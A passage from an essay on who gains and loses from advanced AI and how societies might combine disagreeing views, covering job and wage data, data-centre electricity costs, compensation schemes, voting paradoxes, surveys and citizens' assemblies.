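The result depends on what counts as being badly off. If it means having few years left, older people get extra weight and the launch comes even sooner. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, a life is complete at about 70 and later years add little, so the young have the strongest claim and the best delay becomes significantly longer. He rejects this view, partly because most people want to go on living well past 70. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one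 month of a remaining year for excellent health.

Bostrom's planner gives everyone the same chance of a long life, and Bostrom leaves aside the possibility that the developers or the citizens of the leading country would gain more than others. That omission matters as much here as the growth rate does in Jones's model, because someone who never receives the treatment bears the risk of the launch without benefiting from it.

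These calculations also leave out consent. Showing that poor people would gain from a gamble doesn't show that they would agree to it, and Bostrom acknowledges that what serves someone's interests may not match what they want. An old person, for example, might prefer to wait for a grandchild's sake. Bostrom's surgery analogy fails here because a patient can refuse an operation, while people who would refuse this gamble can't opt out.

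### Sharing a risk equally can make it more catastrophic

Sharing danger equally can increase the chance that many people die together, even though it seems fair. Ralph Keeney proved this in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). For example, if one of two people takes on a 20% risk of death, at most one of them can die from it, but if each takes a separate 10% risk instead, there is a 1% chance that both die.

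| How they divide the risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person takes 20% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Each takes a separate 10% | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| A coin toss decides who takes 20% | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Both face the same 10% accident | 90% | 0% | 10% |

The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in every row. Dividing the risk equally in the second row creates a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) that both people die. When the risks are independent, the chance that both die is the product of the two risks, which for a fixed total is largest when they are equal. Anyone who mainly wants to avoid this worst outcome must therefore prefer to put the whole risk on one person, and choosing the equal split means accepting a higher chance that both die.

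Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that Keeney's proof assumes the risks are independent. They think this limits its relevance to real catastrophes, where one cause often affects many people. The lower half of the table shows why the assumption matters. A coin toss gives each person a 10% risk beforehand and rules out both dying, so equality and safety no longer conflict. A shared accident also gives each person a 10% risk, but if one dies, both do.

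As in the shared accident, everyone faces the same risk of extinction, so nobody can complain of bearing more than their share. Complaints about fairness are about who benefits and who decides. But with ordinary misuse and error, governments can choose where the danger falls. If a health service tries a new AI system in one region first, that region's patients bear all the early risk, but a hidden fault can't harm the whole country at once. Choosing the region by lot, or paying a region that volunteers, would make the trial fairer without exposing the rest of the country to the fault.

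Distributional weights don't determine how much worse it is for people to die together. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, show that a planner who adds up two people's expected welfare is indifferent between a coin toss that decides which of them dies and one that decides whether both die or neither does. This remains true if the planner gives priority to people with worse prospects, because each person has a 50% chance of dying either way.

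Existing surveys are a weak guide to what people would want for a risk to all of humanity. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), most people preferred one certain death to separate small risks for everyone, a choice that avoids the chance of many deaths. But in 13 of the 19 results from such studies that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed, people leaned towards the gamble with the larger possible disaster. Most of the studies involved fewer than 1,000 deaths, and wording had a large effect. In one experiment, 72% chose the certain option when the question described lives saved, while 78% chose the gamble when it described the same outcomes as deaths.

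### Jobs, wages and profits

The best-known sign that some workers are losing out comes from American hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. There are now about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than if the trend from 2005 to 2019 had continued. The report attributes the gap to firms not hiring, rather than to layoffs.

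The fall of 700,000 is a measured change in employment, but the 1.5 million is a comparison with a baseline that nobody can observe. The report itself names higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. The entry-level share of job postings is more telling. In industries where AI use is widespread, it was 3% to 8% below its recent average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the wider economy. Even this could have another explanation. According to IBISWorld's *More Degrees, Tougher Odds*, researchers at the London School of Economics found that remote work predicts the decline in entry-level hiring better than AI does.

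Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, used records of what people do with Claude to identify occupations that use AI heavily. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, they report that real wage growth in these occupations fell by 6.7% relative to other occupations after 2023. The fall was 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and 24.3% for service workers. They found no significant effect on top earners' pay and no detectable effect on the number of jobs.

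This doesn't necessarily contradict the hiring figures. Edlich and Slok compare occupations with one another, so a slowdown that affected all of them equally would not show up. Also, anything else that held back pay in the heavy-use occupations after 2023 would look like an effect of AI.

They estimate that 5.8 million workers lose a total of $28 billion a year, or about $4,800 each, and suggest that firms are keeping the gains from AI by holding down wages. If so, the loss cancels out in an unweighted total, because owners gain every dollar that workers lose. If the workers consumed $25,000 a year each and the owners $200,000, then under the weights above the workers' loss would count as $224 billion and the owners' gain as $28 billion. But it is uncertain whether owners received the money, since only a minority of the organisations in McKinsey's 2026 survey reported that AI had contributed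 to profit.

Forecasts suggest larger changes, but employers' forecasts have been too high so far. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) compares two rounds of McKinsey's survey. In the earlier round, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the next, 14% said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change.

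Over a longer period, *Workforce in motion*, another McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that about 11 million American workers (range 6 to 16 million) may need to move out of declining occupations. The American economy could still create more jobs than automation replaces, but the people who held the old jobs could suffer large losses. More than 70% of the declining employment could be in the two lowest-paid fifths of jobs, while about 60% of the growth could be in the two highest-paid fifths. Only about one in seven of the workers who need to move could do so with little or no retraining, and roughly 85% of the growing jobs require a credential.

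Evidence that AI is concentrating power is harder to find than evidence about pay, and most of it is also forecasts. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey ranked concentration of power among the five most severe risks. Distributional weights deal poorly with this risk because they apply to income. Suppose AI replaces most workers and its owners pay each of them a generous allowance. The calculation would count nobody as worse off, but the workers could no longer strike or take another job, so they would have little to bargain with if the owners decided to stop paying.

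### Electricity bills near data centres

During the 2026 midterm campaign, many advertisements blamed data centres for higher electricity prices. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called data centres a "massive force to reduce the price of electricity" (McDonald, 2026, *Data Centers and Electricity Prices*). They can raise or lower prices, depending on how much a utility has to build and who pays for it.

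Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so its customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour towards those costs. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If serving it requires new lines and power stations costing $100 million a year, the charge falls to 9.2 cents. If they cost $300 million a year, it rises to 10.8 cents. If the utility takes on that $300 million a year but the data centre never opens, the other customers pay 13 cents.

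A report by consultants at the Brattle Group estimates that data centers could realistically lower electricity prices for other customers by up to 6% or raise them by up to 9%. Roberts (2026) interviewed two of its authors for *The truth about data centers and electricity prices* and reports that regulators control most of the factors that determine whether prices rise or fall.

So far the measured effects on household prices are mostly small. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a working paper by researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, who studied 385 data centres and 42 utilities between 2020 and 2025. They estimate that new data centres raised household prices by $1.70 per megawatt-hour, about 4% of the total increase over the period. A household using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $1.70 more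 each month. Industrial customers paid $5.40 more per megawatt-hour, or 15% of their increase. The researchers found no discernible price rise from sites belonging to the largest technology companies, but did find one from sites that rent space to other firms.

An MIT working paper estimates that data centers raised American household electricity rates by 2.1%, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At the July 2026 price of 18.31 cents, that is about $3.80 a month for the same household. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Tuvel, 2026) answers "mostly not yet."

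Researchers at Cornell University studied who paid for the grid and reached a more worrying result. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports that data centre growth led to $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs on four large American grids in 2025. The data centres paid $3.12 billion, or 38%, and most of the remaining $5.13 billion fell on residents. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) adds that poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share. These findings are compatible with the two price studies, which measure average price changes across many places, while Cornell's 38% is a share of infrastructure costs in 2025 alone.

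A small average increase in energy bills can still be unfair. An extra $20 a year takes eight times as large a share of a $25,000 budget as of a $200,000 one, and poor households can't easily cut back on heating. They may pay a larger share of their budgets even if companies don't favour poor areas when deciding where to build. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber find that data centres are not systematically located in poorer communities or in those with more non-White residents. They expect disputes to concentrate in the least densely populated areas, and Darbro reports that 67% of planned American sites are rural.

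Utilities often recover the cost of new infrastructure over many years, so today's bills may understate what households are already committed to paying. The Roosevelt Institute's *Virginia's Data Center Alley Is a Cautionary Tale for Equity and Climate* reports that a ruling has households paying 55% of a nearly $8 billion infrastructure plan from Dominion, a Virginia utility. How unfair that is depends on how much of the work households needed anyway. The Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University notes that such questions are hard to answer because rate-setting is opaque.

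Future prices are much less certain. Fortune (2026) reports a study projecting that average American wholesale electricity costs will rise by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade, mainly because of data centres and partly because of cryptocurrency mining. Household prices would rise by a smaller percentage because wholesale power is only part of a household bill.

### What local opposition can achieve

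Local opponents stopped at least 25 American data centre projects in 2025, four times as many as in 2024, according to thinc.blog's *Put Data Centers to Work* (2026). More than a dozen states have since considered moratoria. Fortune lists electricity costs among the reasons for AI's recent fall in the polls. Local objections can also concern water, noise and land.

A cancelled project shows that local people had enough power to stop it, but not that it would have done more harm than good. Suppose a data centre is worth $30 million a year to its owner and costs its neighbours $12 million. If the town can't refuse, the owner builds and pays nothing. If it can, the two sides have $18 million a year to gain from an agreement, and any annual payment to the town between $12 million and $30 million leaves both better off. The right to refuse is therefore valuable to a town even if it plans to accept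 the project.

A statewide moratorium prevents such a deal. It can make sense as a temporary measure while regulators write rules for sharing costs, since a utility can't easily undo a bad contract once it has built the lines. A permanent moratorium would also block projects that towns want, and companies would build some of them in states where residents have less power to object.

### Ways to pay the losers

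*Separate tariffs* for large power users address electricity bills most directly. Researchers at Penn State suggest making data centres pay for the new infrastructure they need. In the example above, the data centre would pay the whole $300 million, and other customers would pay no more than before. One tool Roberts discusses is a minimum bill, which makes the data centre pay for the capacity it reserved even if it uses less. This protects other customers from the 13-cent outcome if the demand never appears.

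A stricter option is to separate data centres from the public grid. Harvard Magazine's *How AI Could Be Raising Your Energy Bill* (2025) describes a proposal for private energy parks that supply only data centres. Households would avoid the risk of subsidising the data centres, but they would lose the chance to share the grid's fixed costs with a large new customer. If the parks burned gas, people living nearby would breathe the pollution.

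*Community payments* suit harms close to the site, such as noise and lost land. The article on thinc.blog describes a proposal to allow data centres to be built only if they lower local electricity bills. Such payments don't reach people elsewhere on the grid whose bills also rise. Poor towns may also accept much less than rich ones because they need the money more. Bargaining could then move the harm to poor places, even though every agreement looked voluntary. A minimum payment set by the state would limit this.

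Neither remedy helps a graduate who can't find work. *Taxes on AI profits* could, because the government can spend the money on people with no connection to a data centre. But a profit tax raises little while companies spend heavily to grow, and they may be able to report profits in countries with lower taxes. It also misses the gains customers get from lower prices.

How governments spend the money matters too. The economist Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues that full employment should come before cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. In a tight job market, workers can turn down a bad offer, so his plan would protect some of the bargaining power that cash payments don't replace. The plan would work less well if machines eventually do most of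 those jobs better and more cheaply, since the government would then be paying people mainly to be employed.

*Public shares in AI wealth* would give citizens part of the companies' value. Suppose a public fund owned 5% of AI companies worth $5 trillion and paid out 4% of its holdings each year. That would be $10 billion, or about $30 for each American, far less than the $4,800 that Edlich and Slok estimate an affected worker loses. If the companies became 20 times as valuable, the payment would be about $600. Public shares are therefore more useful as insurance against a future in which most income goes to the owners of AI than as compensation for losses today. They would also give the government a financial interest in companies it regulates, and it might hesitate to delay a dangerous model if the delay would cut every citizen's payment.

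Nobody can be compensated after human extinction, so payment for that risk would have to be made beforehand. If a life is valued at $10 million, a 0.1% risk of death is worth $10,000 a person, or $80 trillion for 8 billion people. People in poor countries would probably accept less, but even a tenth of that sum is about 20 times the $400 billion that five technology companies invested in 2025. A developer could promise to share the gains afterwards, but the money would exist only if the gamble succeeded, and the people exposed to the risk never agreed to it.

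## Combining the judgements of people who disagree

People can't be compensated for extinction, so it matters whether they accept the risk beforehand. They will disagree, and someone has to combine their answers into one decision. The method of combining them can determine that decision, so whoever picks the method has some power over it.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

Suppose three voters rank three options for a powerful AI system.

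| Voter | First choice | Second | Last | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Proceed | Slow | Stop | The benefits are large and the risk is small |
| Ben | Slow | Stop | Proceed | Safety research needs more time |
| Carla | Stop | Proceed | Slow | Slowing down lets careless rivals take the lead |

Ana and Carla prefer proceeding to slowing, Ana and Ben prefer slowing to stopping, and Ben and Carla prefer stopping to proceeding. Whatever the group chooses, two of the three would rather have something else. If they vote on two options at a time, the chair can get any result by choosing the order. To get a stop, for example, the chair first has them vote between proceeding and slowing. Proceeding wins that vote and then loses to stopping in the next one.

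The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem goes beyond majority voting. His theorem is that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet all of the following conditions. The rule should work for any rankings people might have, and should always give a complete ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. No one person's preferences should always decide the outcome.

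Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Scoring rules avoid cycles, but their ranking of two options can depend on whether a third is available. Suppose three of five voters rank "proceed" first, "slow" second and "stop" last, while the other two rank "slow" first, "stop" second and "proceed" last. With two points for a first place and one for a second, "slow" wins with 7 points, against 6 for "proceed" and 2 for "stop". Without "stop" on the ballot, "proceed" wins by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind. The three could also get their way by pretending to like "slow" least, which would give "proceed" 6 points, "stop" 5 and "slow" 4. Any rule that uses voters' rankings to choose among three or more options sometimes rewards this kind of lie, unless one person or pure chance can decide the outcome.

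Cycles can be avoided when opinions have some structure. If everyone sees the options as points on a line from fast to slow, and prefers those closer to their own favourite, some option will win or tie against every other. Carla breaks this pattern by ranking the middle option last. American opinion seems to fit it fairly well. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies for advanced AI. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8% and a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. Standards beat both alternatives, so there was no cycle.

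Another way round the theorem is to use more information than rankings. A planner who knows how much each person gains or loses can add up the amounts, as in expected-welfare calculations. But someone then has to decide how Ana's gain compares with Ben's loss, and Ana and Ben both have a reason to exaggerate.

### Accepting the reasons and rejecting the conclusion

A group can also contradict itself when it only has to decide yes or no. Suppose a panel of three has to decide whether to pause an AI project.

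| | The risk exceeds 1% | A risk above 1% requires a pause | Pause the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second member | Yes | No | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. The second would pause only at a higher risk, and the third thinks the project is safe enough. A majority accepts each of the two claims that together require a pause, but a majority also votes against pausing, a result known as the doctrinal paradox.

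If the panel votes on the reasons, the project pauses even though two of the three members oppose pausing. If it votes on the pause directly, the project continues, but the panel can't explain why without contradicting one of its own majorities. When a government has scientists estimate the risk and legislators set the limit, it is in effect voting on the reasons. That is probably the better method for AI, because people who bear a risk can reasonably ask for an explanation, and a stated limit also applies to the next project. As with any risk threshold, the legislators should set the limit before they see the estimate.

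### Combining beliefs with values

Separating facts from values suggests averaging people's beliefs, averaging their values and then choosing the option with the highest expected welfare. When everyone agrees on the probabilities, a good argument supports something close to this method. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, in that case, a group that maximises expected welfare and respects unanimous preferences must use a weighted sum of its members' welfare.

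The argument fails when people disagree about the probabilities. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) assumes that a group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values. It also requires the group to adopt any belief that all members share and never to choose an option when everyone prefers another. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved that the group must then take its beliefs from a single member. Philippe Mongin proved a related result in 1995. According to the economist Pivato, Harsanyi's theorem is false unless everyone has the same beliefs.

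A race between two AI developers shows what goes wrong. Winning is worth +10 to the winner and losing is worth −15 to the loser, perhaps because the loser cut corners on safety and has nothing to show for it. Staying out is worth 0 to both. Each developer thinks it has an 85% chance of winning, so each expects

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 15 = 6.25

and both want to race. But their chances can't add up to 170%. If we average their beliefs, each has a 50% chance, and each should expect

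0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5

A group has to approve the race if it respects unanimity, but reject it if it averages its members' beliefs and values. Racing benefits a developer on average only if it has more than a 60% chance of winning, and two rivals can't both have that. An outsider who adds up the developers' results doesn't need to know which one is stronger, because the total is −5 whoever wins.

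The example is adapted from *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004), in which two gentlemen are about to fight a duel, each at least 85% sure that he will win. Mongin (2016, written in 1997) calls this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*, because the two men want opposite results and hold contradictory beliefs, and the two disagreements cancel out. Gilboa and colleagues conclude that society shouldn't treat the agreement as a reason to allow the duel, but not that society should forbid it. They would have society respect unanimity only when people agree on the probabilities involved. This weaker condition removes the impossibility, and society's beliefs and values must then each be a weighted combination of its members'.

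The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and without further conditions it allows one person to have all the weight. The weights therefore have to be chosen on other grounds. The choice matters a great deal for AI, where expert estimates of extinction risk run from below 0.01% to above 95%. Averaging those two figures gives about 48% if they count equally and about 10% if the lower one gets nine-tenths of the weight.

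*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a test that needs no weights. An agreement counts if some single belief would make everyone want it. The reasoning is that people can be mistaken in their beliefs but not in their tastes. The race fails the test because no shared estimate of the odds would make both developers enter. Suppose instead that two governments are considering funding a safety laboratory, and each would find it worthwhile at any chance of success above 20%. One puts the chance at 40% and the other at 70%. Their agreement to fund it passes because both would still want to if they shared an estimate of 50%.

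Agreement about probabilities can also mislead, a problem that *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) discusses as "complementary ignorance". Suppose a disaster requires two faults in a system. One team has found the first fault and thinks there is a 10% chance that the second exists. Another team has found the second and thinks there is a 10% chance that the first exists. Both put the risk of disaster at 10%, so a rule that keeps any estimate everyone shares would adopt that figure. If the teams shared their findings, they would know that the system has both faults. People should therefore share what they know before anyone combines their estimates, which is difficult when they are competitors with trade secrets.

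Many people have a range of probabilities in mind rather than an exact one. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) cites a 2016 result by Danan and colleagues that, in this case, a society that respects unanimity can take everyone's tastes into account only if everyone's ranges share at least one probability. Ranges of 1–5% and 3–20% overlap, for example, but a range that stops at 0.1% doesn't overlap with one that starts at 50%. The paper adds a theorem that a different form of the unanimity principle conflicts with respecting everyone's tastes even when everyone has the same range.

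Consent still matters. Many people would let developers race to build powerful AI if the race endangered only the developers, just as adults are allowed to make foolish bets. But the race also endangers people outside it, and the developers can't consent on their behalf.

### What people say they want

Americans are mostly wary of AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Forty percent expected its effect on society over the next 20 years to be negative, 16% positive and 31% equally positive and negative. They were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one.

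When polls set speed against safety, few Americans choose speed. Gallup asked American adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules, and 9% chose speed. In a Fox News poll of registered voters, reported by Balara (2025), about eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. According to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), only 23% wanted companies to develop AI quickly to speed up breakthroughs if that meant mistakes along the way.

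These majorities are large, but the choices are vague. "More slowly" could mean that a cancer drug arrives a month late or 20 years late, and someone who accepts the first delay might refuse the second. People also want things that may conflict. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports two polls of registered voters by Change Research. In March 2025, most of the 2,299 respondents supported keeping America's lead. In April 2026, most of the 2,702 respondents chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A politician could truthfully quote either majority, just as members of the panel could quote its vote on the reasons or on the pause.

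Apparent support for a policy can change by 20 to 40 percentage points depending on which alternative a poll offers. The first four rows below come from the AI Policy Institute's American poll. The last two come from polling in Australia by Minderoo, a philanthropic foundation.

| Policy | What people could choose instead | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Ban more powerful AI until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% |
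| The same ban | Mandatory safety standards | 21% |
| Ban local data centres | Data centres with no AI rules | 57% |
| The same ban | Data centres with AI safeguards | 38% |
| Strict AI rules | One other option | 69% |
| Strict AI rules | Balanced or minimal rules | 36% |

Giving both answers can be rational. Someone who likes standards best and no regulation least will choose a ban over no regulation but reject it in favour of standards. But a campaigner could report either that 63% of voters want a ban or that 21% do. Neither figure means much unless readers know which alternative voters were offered, just as a benefit means little without a baseline.

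Support is highest when the question offers no alternative. In the same American poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The ban that only 21% chose over standards is broader, because it covers any system more powerful than today's, but the two proposals are similar. People tend to agree with a statement that sounds sensible and mentions no drawbacks. The AI Policy Institute's results are more informative. It asked about federal oversight in eight differently worded questions and found support of 59% to 78%. Its sample came from volunteers on internet panels, so the margin of error of 4.2 points probably understates the uncertainty.

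Opponents can make a poll more trustworthy by writing it together. In 2024 Daniel Colson, director of the AI Policy Institute, agreed the questions for a poll on SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, with an economist who opposed it. The institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that more than six in ten of the state's voters still supported the bill. Pollsters can also improve a survey by varying several features of a policy at once. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers respondents pairs of proposals that differ in whether they aim at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms write the rules, and whether the rules are national or international. Researchers can then estimate how much each feature matters to people, instead of asking about one and leaving respondents to guess the rest.

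### How much catastrophic risk people accept

The Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, which polled 933 Australians in 2025, is one of the few surveys that put numbers on catastrophic risk. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports that 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%. A majority would support a delay of 50 years. Half would refuse to accept a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

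These answers are far more cautious than the calculations of economists and philosophers. By Bostrom's life-expectancy test, 20 extra years would be worth a risk of up to 33%. The ten-year delay also looks harmful by that standard. If the catastrophe is extinction, cutting the risk by 4.5 percentage points saves, on average, about 360 million of the world's 8 billion people. At today's death rate, about 620 million people would die during the delay. If AI could have saved all of them, the delay would cause more deaths among people now alive than it prevented.

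People who support the delay may doubt that AI would save so many lives, care about their grandchildren, or think it wrong to gamble with everyone's life, all of which would be reasonable grounds for caution. They may also be reacting to the wording more than the numbers. Someone who says yes to both a ten-year delay and a 50-year delay, which many respondents would not outlive, may mainly mean that safety matters. As Noetel describes it, the question mentioned the fall in risk but not the deaths during the wait. A survey that mentioned both, and varied the numbers between respondents, would show whether people are weighing one against the other.

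Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), a text-message survey of 3,543 Australian adults, found that 25% said AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years, up from 20% in 2023. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both say yes, so the 25% figure can't be compared with a risk threshold. In the same survey, 65% thought AI creates more problems than it solves and 35% thought the opposite. Respondents couldn't choose "equally both", which three in ten Americans chose when Pew offered it.

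### Citizens' assemblies and deliberative polls

Most people answer a survey within minutes, often about something they have hardly considered. Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, are designed to show what people would think with more time and information. As *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the method, organisers poll a random sample of the public and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants talk in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then answer the poll again. Average opinion often shifts substantially, and people from opposing camps can move closer together on complicated policies.

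The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes the largest recent deliberative forum on AI agents. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed how agents should behave. Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere backed the forum, and academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but became more open to those if the user had to approve the final action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms rather than guess. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports some large changes of opinion in an earlier forum for Meta, where the views of chatbot users and non-users moved closer together.

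Another Stanford poll, in October 2025, covered Colorado's law on AI systems that make decisions about people in areas such as housing and health care. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part. The lab compared them with people who did not take part, 273 in the national group and 67 in the Colorado group. These comparisons help because news can change opinions too. If support for a rule rises by 15 points among participants and by 5 points in the comparison group, the discussions probably account for only 10. The margin of error for 52 participants is about 14 points, so the poll could detect only large changes in the Colorado group.

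Citizens' assemblies go further and write their own recommendations. During Belgium's presidency of the EU in 2024, a panel chosen by lot met over three weekends, and Missions Publiques measured its members' attitudes to AI before and after. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals in November 2025, and it also reports on a survey of 734 residents. An Irish jury of 24 people considered AI in health care from September to December 2024 and called for strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025).

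Getting anyone to act on the results is harder. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) calls public consultation an important step but doesn't commit the company to any change. Cohere's chief AI officer, Joelle Pineau, said the results underscored the importance of areas the company already focused on. An Irish parliamentary committee on AI recommended a national citizens' assembly in its first interim report, as SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* notes. It had to ask again in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An assembly would have more influence if the government promised in advance to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date.

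The sponsors also decide what people may discuss. Participants in the companies' forum could say that an agent should ask before making a payment, but the forum's guiding questions presupposed that companies would build agents. The sponsors have the same power as the chair in a voting cycle, and better discussion doesn't remove it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) raises a similar objection to deliberative polls in general, since participants choose from options that someone else fixed in advance. The considered opinion of a few hundred people is also only hypothetically the opinion of the rest of the public, who haven't read the briefing and may not accept its conclusions.

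How organisers choose participants and speakers matters as much as the discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. The median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from about 50% before the event to about 70% after it. The event included a two-sided conversation, but the audience had chosen to come and was already very worried. The change shows that the arguments can persuade such people, but it is weak evidence of how a random sample would respond to a balanced panel.

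### Who should have the final say

*Voting* works best on a single yes-or-no question, where majority rule is the only method that treats voters alike, treats the two options alike and always responds when someone changes their mind. It can also be good at finding facts. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, their majority is right about 98% of the time, but if each has only a 40% chance, it is wrong about 98% of the time. People who all follow the same few commentators aren't judging independently, so a large majority on the risk of extinction may be much weaker evidence than it looks. Voting also leaves out children and future generations, who have the most to lose.

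*Delegating to experts* makes sense for questions such as whether a model can help someone make a weapon, which few voters could test. It makes less sense for deciding how much risk is acceptable, because knowing how a model works doesn't give anyone special authority over other people's lives. Experts may also share blind spots or work for the companies they assess. Neither the government nor AI companies have broad public trust. In Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. When asked to choose between the two, voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%.

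*Deliberation* improves the opinions that go into a decision. It may also make voting cycles less likely if it leads people to arrange the options along the same line. An assembly that still disagrees at the end has to vote or let somebody decide.

Veto rights protect people from risks they haven't accepted, but they also block some good projects. Suppose nine developers each assess the same system, and each has a 10% chance of getting it wrong, whether the system is safe or dangerous. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of a wrong decision depends greatly on how many of them must agree before the system goes ahead.

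| Who must judge the system safe | Chance that a dangerous system goes ahead | Chance that a safe system is held back |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 61% | Almost zero |
| At least five of the nine | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All nine | Almost zero | 61% |

When any developer may proceed alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Philosophers call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It can happen even when everyone means well, because any of them can make an honest mistake. A majority rule does far better in the table because the mistakes cancel out. Much of that advantage disappears if developers rely on the same tests. If one faulty test misleads all nine of them 10% of the time, every figure in the table becomes 10%.

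There is still a case for letting one actor proceed alone. Many useful inventions would have failed a vote, and competitors with a veto could use it to protect their profits. A single developer may also know something that others don't, or be more careful than the rivals who would otherwise develop the technology first. Amodei makes the latter argument for Anthropic. A veto also favours inaction, because a healthy person can use it to block a treatment but a dying patient can't use it to block the delay.

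These arguments are good for a new medical chatbot, because its owner can withdraw it and its mistakes affect a limited number of people. They are weak for a system that might kill everyone, because nobody could correct the mistake and the people at risk had no say. Every rival can also sincerely believe that it is more careful than the others, just as each can believe it has an 85% chance of winning. Stopping alone differs from launching alone because a developer that wrongly stops loses its own profits and delays some benefits, which others can still provide.

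In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose something close to a collective veto. Countries would halt the development of dangerous AI capabilities until it could continue without risks such as extinction, while people kept using today's safe applications. Any such agreement needs a rule for ending the halt. If every member had to consent, one government could keep the halt in place long after the danger had passed, or demand unrelated concessions for its vote. If any member could resume when it felt ready, the unilateralist's curse would return, because the member least worried about the risks could expose everyone to them. Requiring a large majority would avoid both problems, but the countries with the most advanced AI would have to accept that the others could outvote them.

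## Why developers weigh the risks differently from society

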